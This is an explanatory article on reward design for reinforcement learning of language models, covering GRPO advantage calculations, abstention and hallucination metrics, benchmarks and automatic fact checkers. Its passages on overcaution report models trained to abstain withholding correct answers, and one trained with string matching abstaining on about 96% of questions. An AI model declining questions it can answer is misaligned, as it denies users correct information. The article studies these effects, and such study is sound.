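# Reward design for factual recall, hallucination and brevity in reinforcement learning of language models

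## Group-based reinforcement learning and the three reward terms

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. A program scores each answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually apply it last, after pre-training (learning to predict a very large body of text) and supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers). It requires only a way to recognise a good answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write one.

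Researchers call the score the reward, and its design largely determines what the model learns. For questions of fact, developers want the model to state what it learned in pre-training without making anything up. They also don't want it to use thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on reasoning before a one-word answer. These goals partly conflict, and how they conflict depends on the calculation that turns rewards into changes to the model.

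Most of the controlled evidence comes from fairly small models. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the computation required has kept most studies to models of up to 32 billion parameters. By comparison, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters.

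### From a prompt to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt such as "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?", so sampling from it several times can give different answers. Each complete sampled answer, including any reasoning before it, is called a rollout. Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for this prompt. One gives the correct answer, Ouagadougou, two give "I don't know", and one gives Bamako, which is the capital of Mali.

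A verifier then labels each rollout. If the correct answer is short and known, a few lines of code can compare the rollout's answer with it. If the wording can vary, developers often use a second language model as a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) used both methods to train an open model. A rule-based program returned 1 or 0 for mathematics, and a judge model gave chat answers a score between 0 and 1. In the general-purpose stage of *Ministral 3* (2026), a judge checked each rollout against a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria the rollout met.

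The reward converts each label into a number. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the four rollouts above score 1, 0, 0 and −1. The training algorithm uses these scores to adjust the policy, which then produces rollouts for new prompts, and the loop repeats.

### How GRPO uses the scores

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. The established method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to predict how much reward an answer will earn. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO removes the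 second network and instead uses the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt as the baseline.

How far a rollout lies above or below that baseline is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. In the example the mean is 0. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, and the standard deviation is therefore 0.71. The advantages come out at 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (This uses the population standard deviation, as Wen and colleagues write it. Code that divides by one less than the group size gives 1.22 instead of 1.41.)

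In its simplest form, the update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Ouagadougou becomes more likely and Bamako less likely, while the update doesn't directly change the probability of the abstentions. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is reinforced as much as sound reasoning that reaches it. Wen and colleagues prove that sound reasoning still becomes more likely on average, provided that it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

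The full objective adds two restraints, the first of which is clipping. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled the rollout, then multiplies that ratio by the advantage. *ReCo* (2026) uses a clip range of 0.2, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% in a good rollout or fallen by 20% in a bad one. This keeps one lucky batch from moving the policy too far. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is then exactly 1.

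The second restraint, the KL penalty, applies over the whole of training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. PPO training for language models had commonly subtracted this penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the objective, so rollouts in a group are compared only on the reward terms that the developer wrote. It used a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 64 rollouts per question.

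### Two consequences for reward design

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes much of what a developer puts into a reward. The table applies this formula to the same four rollouts with different scores.

| Scores (correct, abstain, abstain, wrong) | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 6, 5, 5, 4 (add 5 to each) | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 10, 0, 0, −10 (multiply by 10) | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
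| 1, 0, 0, −3 (harsher penalty for the wrong answer) | 1.00, 0.33, 0.33, −1.67 |

Only reward differences within the group matter, and after the division only the relative sizes of those differences matter. The last row shows that a change in reward design can affect responses whose own scores stay the same. Abstentions still score 0, but they are now above the group's average, so training reinforces them. It also reinforces the correct answer almost a third less strongly.

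An abstention's advantage therefore depends on what else is in the group. Wei and colleagues give the example of a group with two rollouts, an abstention and a wrong answer. If every response except a correct answer gets a reward of −1, the two tie and the update cannot favor abstaining over answering wrongly, which is one reason correctness-only rewards encourage guessing. Under the ternary reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1. If the other rollout is a correct answer instead, the abstention's advantage is −1.

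The tie is an example of the other consequence, which is that the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Every advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the policy. For a reward with two values, *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that the gradient is non-zero only if the group contains at least one success and at least one failure.

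This matters a lot for recall. If the model produces a fact in 5% of its attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer about 66% of the time, and under a correct-or-not reward those groups provide no learning signal. Using 64 rollouts reduces the figure to below 4% but requires eight times as much sampling. A fact that never appears in any rollout cannot be rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference model's, but this amplifies something the model can already do some of the time.

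Ties are common in practice. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 16 rollouts per prompt and gave zero reward to any answer over a length limit. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts scored zero for nearly half of the prompts. Later in training, all 16 were correct for close to 40%. They therefore used dynamic sampling, which discards tied groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. But *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) switched dynamic sampling off because its method draws a separate training signal from tied groups.

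### Variants in use in 2026

GRPO was still a standard choice in 2026, though often with parts replaced. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek used it to train specialist models for separate domains, with settings close to those of its earlier work. In the last stage, V4 was trained to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that V4 itself generated. This replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning used for the previous model.

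The best-known variants each alter one or two pieces of the machinery described above:

| Variant | Change to GRPO | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Higher upper clip limit, dynamic sampling, loss averaged over all tokens in the batch | Loss of variety in the rollouts, tied groups |
| Dr. GRPO | No division by the standard deviation, no per-answer length averaging | Overweighting of very easy and very hard questions, a length bias |
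| GSPO | One probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token | Unstable updates, above all in mixture-of-experts models |
| CISPO | Limits the ratio but lets clipped tokens keep contributing | Lost signal from clipped tokens |
| SAPO | A smooth gate in place of the hard clip | Lost signal from clipped tokens |

(A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters.) *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, treats these variants as remedies for particular failures, to use when those failures appear. That seems the right way to use them, since they have little theory behind them. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) describes most of the clipping changes as heuristics that happen to work.

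Developers also combine them. *Olmo 3* took dynamic sampling, the higher clip limit and token-level averaging from DAPO, and dropped the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The last change is meant to reduce the extra weight that the division gives to a lone correct rollout. With the division, a correct rollout's advantage is 2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, and 1.00 if four are correct. Without it, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5. Multiplying every reward by 10 then changes the size of the update, but adding a constant still has no effect.

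The KL penalty has become less common. *Olmo 3* removed it and reported no instability as a result, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted it because a second model would not fit in the memory of two processors. *ReCo* still uses the penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it with a corrected estimate of the divergence. The defaults of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, are a fair guide to ordinary practice. *grpo trainer* (2026), a reference page for the library, lists a default KL coefficient of zero and DAPO's loss, with rewards still scaled within each group. The page marks the original per-answer averaging as "not recommended".

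It is hard to say in general how much the choice of variant matters. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* compared GSPO, DAPO and CISPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, using two benchmarks of open-ended answers. The best and worst variants differed by 2.9 points on one benchmark and 1.9 on the other. Adding the paper's own rewards and a self-distillation signal raised scores by 1.4 to 4.3 points, so in this one setting the variant and the training signal mattered to a similar degree.

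### Recall, invention and length

A reward for factual answers can then take this form:

reward = credit for recall − a × penalty for invented content − b × penalty for long reasoning

The developer chooses the weights a and b. Common software is also designed for weighted sums. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, for example, accepts several reward functions and adds up their outputs.

Recall means producing a correct fact from the model's own weights, without a document or search engine. The recall term is the part of the reward that rises with correct facts. It can be 1 for the right answer to a short question, or grow with coverage on a long one, where coverage is the share of relevant true facts that the answer includes. Developers want this term because a model can know a fact and still fail to produce it on a given attempt, as in the example, where one rollout in four named the right capital.

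The penalty for invented content lowers the reward when an answer makes false or unsupported claims. It may be a fixed deduction for a wrong short answer, or one that grows with the number or share of bad claims in a long answer. Wei and colleagues argue for the penalty using the examples of law and medicine, where a model that answers fewer questions but reliably admits ignorance is more trustworthy than one that gives more correct answers but makes up an answer whenever it doesn't know.

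"Hallucination" covers two different faults: an answer can contradict a text that the user supplied, or it can be false about the world. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that wrongly gives Bobo-Dioulasso as the capital of Burkina Faso. A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article but false about the world, while one that silently substitutes Ouagadougou is true but unfaithful. This is a practical problem for systems that retrieve documents, which can contain errors, as Wei and colleagues note. The two faults need different verifiers because checking faithfulness requires only the supplied text, while checking truth requires a reference answer or outside evidence. A reward based on only one check can therefore penalize an answer that passes the other. A pure recall question has no source text, so the penalty has to target falsehood about the world.

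The penalty for long reasoning is based on the number of tokens the model generates. Long reasoning traces cost money and make users wait, and Liu and colleagues point out that models often write them for questions that need much less. The simplest version of the penalty, used in their experiments, gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed limit. Other versions deduct a little for every extra token.

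Even a small length penalty can have a large effect, because each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four rollouts are correct and the length penalty takes off 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The rewards are 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The shortest answer is reinforced and the longest discouraged as strongly as if one had been right and the other wrong. When all the rollouts are equally correct, length alone determines the advantages, however small its weight. If all four are wrong, the same penalty reinforces the shortest wrong answer. A gated length penalty, which applies only to correct rollouts, prevents this. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Liu and colleagues do, would normally keep the effect of small length differences small, because most of the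 batch's variation comes from correctness.

Brevity can also reduce recall directly. On SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 45.0% correctly with no reasoning, 46.2% in its "high" reasoning mode and 57.9% in its "max" mode. Its developers trained the "max" mode with weaker length penalties, but they also gave it a longer context and an instruction to reason thoroughly, so the penalty is only one possible cause of the 12-point gap between "high" and "max".

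## Measuring recall, hallucination and token cost

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best score on SimpleQA Verified is 57.9%. The score doesn't show how many of the remaining 42.1% of questions the model answered wrongly and how many it admitted it couldn't answer. A developer needs to measure these outcomes separately, starting before training, to have a baseline for later results.

### Correct, abstaining and wrong

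Each response to a question with one short answer is correct, an abstention or wrong. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, write the rates of these three outcomes as T, U and F, with T + U + F = 1. F, the hallucination rate, is a share of all questions, so a model can lower it by abstaining more. Accuracy on attempted questions is T / (T + F).

Two summary scores combine these rates. Wei and colleagues define truthfulness as w₁T + w₂U − w₃F, with default weights of 1, 0 and 1. In the default form this is T − F, so one wrong answer cancels one correct answer, and a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The weight on abstentions is left to the needs of the application. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score instead:

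Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T

The more questions a model answers, the more this formula weights its errors. The more it abstains, the more the formula weights its total of correct answers. Here are both scores for two invented models with equal accuracy:

| Model | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Truthfulness | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 50% | −10 | 49 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 30 | 65 |

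For model A, Rely is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49, and for model B it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. B does better on both scores, although the two models have the same accuracy.

However, Rely can fall when a model replaces wrong answers with abstentions. Because the three rates add up to 1, the formula simplifies to T + U(1 − U), and the second term is largest when the model abstains on half the questions. Suppose B also learns to abstain on the questions it still gets wrong, so that it is right on 40% of questions and never wrong. Its truthfulness rises from 30 to 40, but its Rely falls from 65 to 64. The problem is worse on hard tests. For a model that knows a fifth of the answers, Rely is 45 if it abstains on half the questions and gets 30% wrong, but only 36 if it abstains on everything it doesn't know.

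The two scores can also move in opposite directions on real results. Gao and colleagues tested R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it seems unable to answer. On biomedical questions, it cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers from 43.9% to 6.5% and its correct answers from 55.8% to 27.9%. Rely fell from 56.1 to 50.5, while truthfulness rose from 11.9 to 21.4. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it is safest to publish the rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions and let readers apply their own weights.

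### Knowledge lost or withheld

If training lowers the share of correct answers, the model may have become worse at producing the facts, or it may still be able to produce them but abstain. A forced-answer test distinguishes these cases by repeating the questions with a prompt that requires a best guess.

Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, using Qwen3-8B before and after training it with a factuality reward. They used PopQA, a set of short questions about both famous and obscure entities, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the trained model was free to abstain, it did so on 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA. When it had to answer, it had lost almost no accuracy, getting 20.6% of PopQA right, against 20.2% before training, and 48.8% of GPQA, against 48.2%. The 4-billion-parameter version stayed at 16.4%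 on PopQA but fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA.

The same test gives an estimate of overcaution. The published rates imply that the trained 8-billion-parameter model answered about 18.0% of PopQA correctly when it could abstain, so it was withholding correct answers to roughly 2.6% of the questions. The equivalent gap on GPQA is just under 5 points, but this is weak evidence of withheld knowledge because each question has four options, and blind guessing on the 27.5% that the model had declined would add nearly 7 points.

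A model may give a wrong forced answer even when the fact is stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction Wikipedia states the fact and two in reverse. They sampled eight responses to each question and counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses were correct on either storage task. They counted it as known only if the model passed that threshold on all four recall questions.

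By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. The recall criterion is strict, so a user who asked only the direct question would see fewer failures. The result still matters for reward design because a reward can make a stored fact easier to produce, whereas a fact the model never stored calls for more pre-training or a larger model.

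### Claims in long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so the usual methods split it into atomic claims that can be checked separately. For example, the sentence "Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, lies on the Niger and has a university" contains three claims, of which the second is false. A language model extracts the claims, a search finds documents on each one, and a language model decides whether the documents support it. FActScore, an early method of this kind, checks claims against Wikipedia. VeriScore, a later one, extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence and uses Google Search to find it.

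If an answer makes N claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is S / N, or two thirds for the sentence above. The long-form hallucination rate is usually one minus the precision. For a set of answers, the rate depends on how it is averaged. Before Tong Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, it made 30.0 claims per biography on average, of which 8.8 were correct, so about 71% of all its claims were wrong. They report a hallucination rate of 76.2% for the same test, probably because they averaged the rates of individual answers, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one.

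Some developers score whole answers instead of individual claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often a response contains any factual error. This standard is much harsher for long answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has only about a 55% chance of being free of errors.

Precision alone rewards saying little, since an answer with a single correct claim scores 100%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports S, the number of supported claims. Averaged over six test sets, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ had lower precision than the non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 of the same size (38.3% against 51.4%), but it stated more supported facts per answer (27.3 against 21.9). A reader who wants a thorough answer and checks it carefully might prefer QwQ, though most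 people probably would not.

Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a list of every relevant fact about, say, Burkina Faso. VeriScore instead uses coverage at K, which is S / K, where K is the median number of claims that the method extracts from answers on a given dataset. With K = 20, an answer with 9 supported claims has a coverage of 0.45. An answer with 30 has a coverage of 1.5, which makes no sense as a share. Xilun Chen and colleagues object to the measure for this reason, and because K is "semi-arbitrary" in that it doesn't reflect how many facts a complete answer would contain. Capping the score at 1 would remove the values above 1 but treat 20 and 40 supported claims as equal. The plain count of supported claims avoids both problems, but it can't be compared between a question with five relevant facts and one with five hundred.

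### Whether the answers are still useful

A model that recited the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score well on precision and on the number of supported claims. To catch this, developers add a preference win rate. A judge model compares the trained model's answer with another model's answer to the same prompt and picks the better one.

The meaning of a win rate depends on the comparison model. Xilun Chen and colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting point, so 50% means no change. They used GPT-4o as the judge in evaluation and a much smaller Llama model in training, which makes it less likely that a good score reflects only the training judge's preferences. Tong Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which compares every model with a fixed reference, and their Qwen3-8B scored 54.7% before any training. A score of 52% after training would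 therefore be a slight gain in the first setup but a loss for Qwen3-8B in the second.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so training a model to be brief can lower its win rate even if the shorter answers contain everything the user needs. AlpacaEval therefore has a length-controlled version that estimates the win rate with the effect of length removed. Length accounted for almost 5 points of the untrained Qwen3-8B's 59.4% win rate on the plain version.

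OpenAI adjusts scores for answer length on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which a grader scores answers against lists of criteria. It subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This correction can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the correction but trailed by 56.5 to 57.0 afterward, because its answers were about 550 characters longer on average.

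### Counting tokens

The mean number of tokens per response determines the total token cost, while the median describes the length a typical user sees. The two can differ greatly. If nine responses take 200 tokens each and one takes 20,000, the mean is 2,180 and the median is 200. A length penalty that only prevents the occasional very long response will cut the mean sharply but barely change the median.

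Reasoning tokens and answer tokens need separate counts, since a developer may want a shorter reasoning trace but a fuller answer. A single total would not show which of the two had changed. Xilun Chen and colleagues found that both rose quickly early in training and then levelled off. It also helps to count tokens separately for correct, abstaining and wrong responses. An abstention can be very short, so a model that abstains more often may look more efficient even if its reasoning on the questions it answers hasn't changed.

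Accuracy at a fixed token limit combines recall and response length in one number. The developer stops every response at, say, 500 tokens, counts unfinished ones as failures and records the accuracy, then repeats this at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The resulting curve is more informative than one average. For a quick lookup service, a model that scores 45% at 500 tokens and 50% at 8,000 is a better choice than one that scores 20% and 60%, but the second model is better for a researcher who can wait.

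Token use varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports how Anthropic's November 2026 model performed at its highest reasoning setting on a general ability index, which isn't specific to factual questions. The model generated 275 million output tokens, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and took nearly four minutes to produce the first token of an answer. It also had the highest score of the 74 models listed. The run used 28.3 billion input tokens, about a hundred times the output, so output length alone would be a poor guide to its cost. For recall questions with one-line prompts, output accounts for nearly all of the cost.

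### The main test sets

The tables below give scores for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any factuality training and without documents to consult. They show roughly how hard each test is.

| Short-answer test | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice school science | 81.7% |
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge trivia | 71.6% |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions | 55.8% |
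| Natural Questions | Real Google searches | 38.7% or 43.9% |
| CRAG | Questions written to test systems that retrieve documents | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require combining facts from two documents | 34.0% |
| MuSiQue | Questions that require longer chains of facts | 10.5% |

Natural Questions has two figures because Gao and colleagues measured 38.7% and Wei and colleagues measured 43.9% for the same model. Differences in the prompt, sampling or grading could each explain this 5-point gap. Many reported improvements are no larger, so comparing a trained model from one paper with a baseline from another is unreliable. Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and used TriviaQA, BioASQ and ARC-Challenge only for testing, which shows whether a model's learned tendency to abstain carries over to unfamiliar subjects and formats.

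For long answers, Xilun Chen and colleagues used six sets of prompts:

| Long-answer test | Prompts | Precision | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFact | 241 fact-seeking instructions from users | 60.2% | 30.7 |
| LongFact | 250 questions that GPT-4 wrote about specific objects | 60.0% | 36.8 |
| FactBench-Hard | 532 chatbot prompts that tend to draw false claims | 53.3% | 28.3 |
| FAVA | 141 requests for information from several sources | 48.3% | 30.7 |
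| Biography | 183 requests for a biography of a named person | 25.9% | 10.3 |
| Factory-Hard | Difficult prompts checked by people | 22.2% | 7.8 |

SimpleQA Verified is the most useful short test for comparing frontier models. Haas, Yona and colleagues (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) made it by cleaning up an earlier OpenAI test that had wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, politics is the largest topic, at 18% of the 1,000 questions, and about three quarters of the answers are a date, person, number or place. Such answers are fairly easy to grade.

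Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. In the notation above, F1 is 2T / (2 − U), which gives 42 for the invented model A and 53 for B. F1 rewards abstention only mildly. A model that answers every question and gets 54% right would score higher than B, even though it is wrong on 46% of questions and B is wrong on 10%.

### Scores of frontier models

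In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 on SimpleQA Verified, at 55.6. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracies of 54.5% for that model and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Mythos Preview reached 70.2% in April 2026, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks that Anthropic published with the model. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, so the margin of error on a score near 70% is almost 3 points either way, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview are effectively tied.

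Google's broader FACTS suite averages four tests, and only one of them, called Parametric, measures recall. The others cover answers based on a supplied document, questions about images, and questions that the model answers with a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average in December 2025, at 68.8%, but its scores varied widely between tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports 69.0% on supplied documents and 46.1% on images, so its scores on recall and search must average about 80%. The Parametric score is therefore a better measure of recall than the overall score.

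Anthropic reports abstentions separately from errors. On 100Q-Hard, its own set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview was correct 60.1% of the time, unsure 12.9% and wrong 27.0%, for a truthfulness score of 33. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, abstained less than Mythos 5 on questions without documents. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers, so it would look better on accuracy alone, but it also gave more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

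OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It counted the responses with any error and checked whether Astra repeated the mistake the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use because it chose them for their difficulty. The test is also hard for outsiders to assess. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items.

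## Building a fact checker fast enough for training

Researchers developed FActScore and VeriScore to evaluate finished models on a few hundred answers at a time. Reinforcement learning needs a label for every rollout, and a training step can't finish until its labels arrive. Tong Chen and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts for each of 16 prompts per step and typically trained for 2,000 steps, or 256,000 answers in total. Xilun Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per long answer for human fact-checking, so labelling that run by hand would cost about $1 million. Developers therefore use automatic verifiers, and any mistakes those verifiers make go into the reward that trains the policy.

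### Short answers with a known reference

String matching uses the least compute and takes almost no time. It works well for fixed formats such as multiple-choice letters but fails on paraphrases. Wei and colleagues cite a question about how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a full sentence saying that she has never won but has been nominated twice, and the model answered 0. A judge model accepted this answer, but a string comparison would have rejected it.

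Such misses can be very common. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's labelled claims with a reference list and found an accuracy of 23.7% with exact matching, but 71.6% with a judge that allowed for paraphrase.

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with their ternary reward on CRAG questions, with documents supplied, once using a judge model as the verifier and once using string matching. The judge-trained model answered 56.6% of questions correctly and 19.4% wrongly. The model trained with string matching answered only 3.6% wrongly, but its truthfulness score (correct minus wrong) was −3.6, so it must have answered almost nothing correctly and abstained about 96% of the time.

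Missed paraphrases could explain this collapse. Suppose the model is right on 75% of its attempts and the rule recognises 60% of the right answers. The rule then accepts only 45% of attempts, so an attempt earns −0.1 on average and an abstention earns 0. Training would teach the model to abstain even when it knows the answer.

A judge model requires one model call per rollout and no search if it has a reference answer. Wei and colleagues instruct the judge to treat the reference as always correct, so any error in it carries over to the reward. Judges also disagree slightly. Three judges gave the finished model truthfulness scores between 35.6 and 39.7. They all ranked it far above the untrained model, but they disagreed about whether ordinary supervised fine-tuning had helped or hurt. The choice of judge could therefore account for a gain of 2 points, but not one of 30.

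Long answers rarely have a reference answer to check against, so the judge must rely on its own knowledge. Xilun Chen and colleagues consider this inadequate because judge models hallucinate too. A judge's ratings may also depend on more than factual accuracy. Tong Chen and colleagues used a judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and correcting a factual error in a sample answer raised the rating by only 0.1. Training Qwen3-8B on those ratings increased its long-form hallucination rate from 61.9% to 65.4%.

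### Checking each claim with a web search

VeriScore extracts claims from an answer sentence by sentence. For a typical answer of 14 sentences, Rajendhran and colleagues counted 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, 23 Google searches, and 23 more model calls to compare each claim with the search results. These steps run mostly in sequence and take about 100 seconds. Checking 256,000 answers of that length would require nearly 6 million searches.

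Most of these steps don't depend on each other. Xilun Chen and colleagues sent all the sentences to the extraction model together, ran the searches at the same time and then checked all the claims together. This cut the time from about 2 minutes per answer to less than 5 seconds, but the amount of work stayed the same. The checker ran eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 H100 GPUs, as many GPUs as training used to update an 8-billion-parameter policy.

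Rajendhran and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a whole answer together with about 4,000 tokens of search results and to list and label every claim in one pass. The searches use the answer's sentences as queries, so they can start before the model extracts the claims. The system, VeriFastScore, is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and its scores for individual answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. GPT-4o, prompted with examples to do the same task, reached only 0.33. Compared claim by claim, VeriFastScore agreed with VeriScore on 66% of claims, gave a different label to 17.6% and missed 15%. These figures measure agreement with another program, so VeriFastScore can score well while repeating VeriScore's errors.

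Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to decide for itself when to search. It groups claims about the same person or thing, labels a group directly if it is confident about every claim in it, and otherwise runs a search whose results all the claims in the group can share. They compared it with older checkers on answers that people had annotated:

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
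|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0 | 89.7% | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |

(Macro-F1 averages one score for supported claims and one for unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by accepting everything. The search counts are averages over this test set and another.)

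Even the best checker in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 without search did better on both measures than VeriScore with search, which suggests that the model reading the evidence matters a great deal. The comparison is rough, because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims they could match to a human-annotated one, and FActScore splits answers so differently that far fewer of its claims matched.

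### Checking the whole answer against stored documents

The prompts in a training set are known in advance, so a developer can collect the evidence before training starts. Tong Chen and colleagues searched Google using the answer supplied with each prompt in their dataset, saved up to 10 web pages per prompt, and discarded prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, each up to 512 tokens long. Qwen3-32B then took the prompt, the rollout and the passages as input and checked for any contradiction.

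The verifier reads the whole answer at once, so it processes the documents once instead of once per claim. Tong Chen and colleagues report 2 to 4 times the throughput of VeriScore, depending on answer length, with four copies of the verifier on 8 H100s. Stored documents also work with claim-by-claim checking. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) matches each prompt with reference knowledge beforehand and uses GPT-4o-mini to check the claims in the reasoning trace against it. This removes the web searches but still requires splitting the text into claims.

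The contradiction check can't catch an error when the saved documents lack evidence against it, because the verifier is prompted to pass any statement that the documents don't contradict. For example, the earlier sentence that wrongly put Ouagadougou on the Niger gets full marks if none of the saved passages mentions a river. Such gaps are most likely when a rollout brings up something that the dataset's own answer didn't, because the saved pages came from a search for that answer.

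VeriScore, by contrast, counts a claim as unsupported unless the search results back it up, so it would catch the invented river. But it would also mark down a true statement about the city's university if the search missed it.

The training data in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), provides an estimate of how many claims are affected by a checker's rule for missing evidence. Of about 693,000 claims by a 14-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia supported 79.6%, contradicted 3.8% and had too little information to settle the other 16.6%. A checker that requires support would therefore penalise about 20% of the claims, while one that looks for contradictions would penalise about 4%.

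### A truthfulness model trained in advance

KLCF does all of its retrieval before training. For each prompt, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) at a high temperature to vary them. A small model extracted the claims, and Qwen2.5-72B compared each one with passages from a local copy of Wikipedia. The researchers used the results to build two resources.

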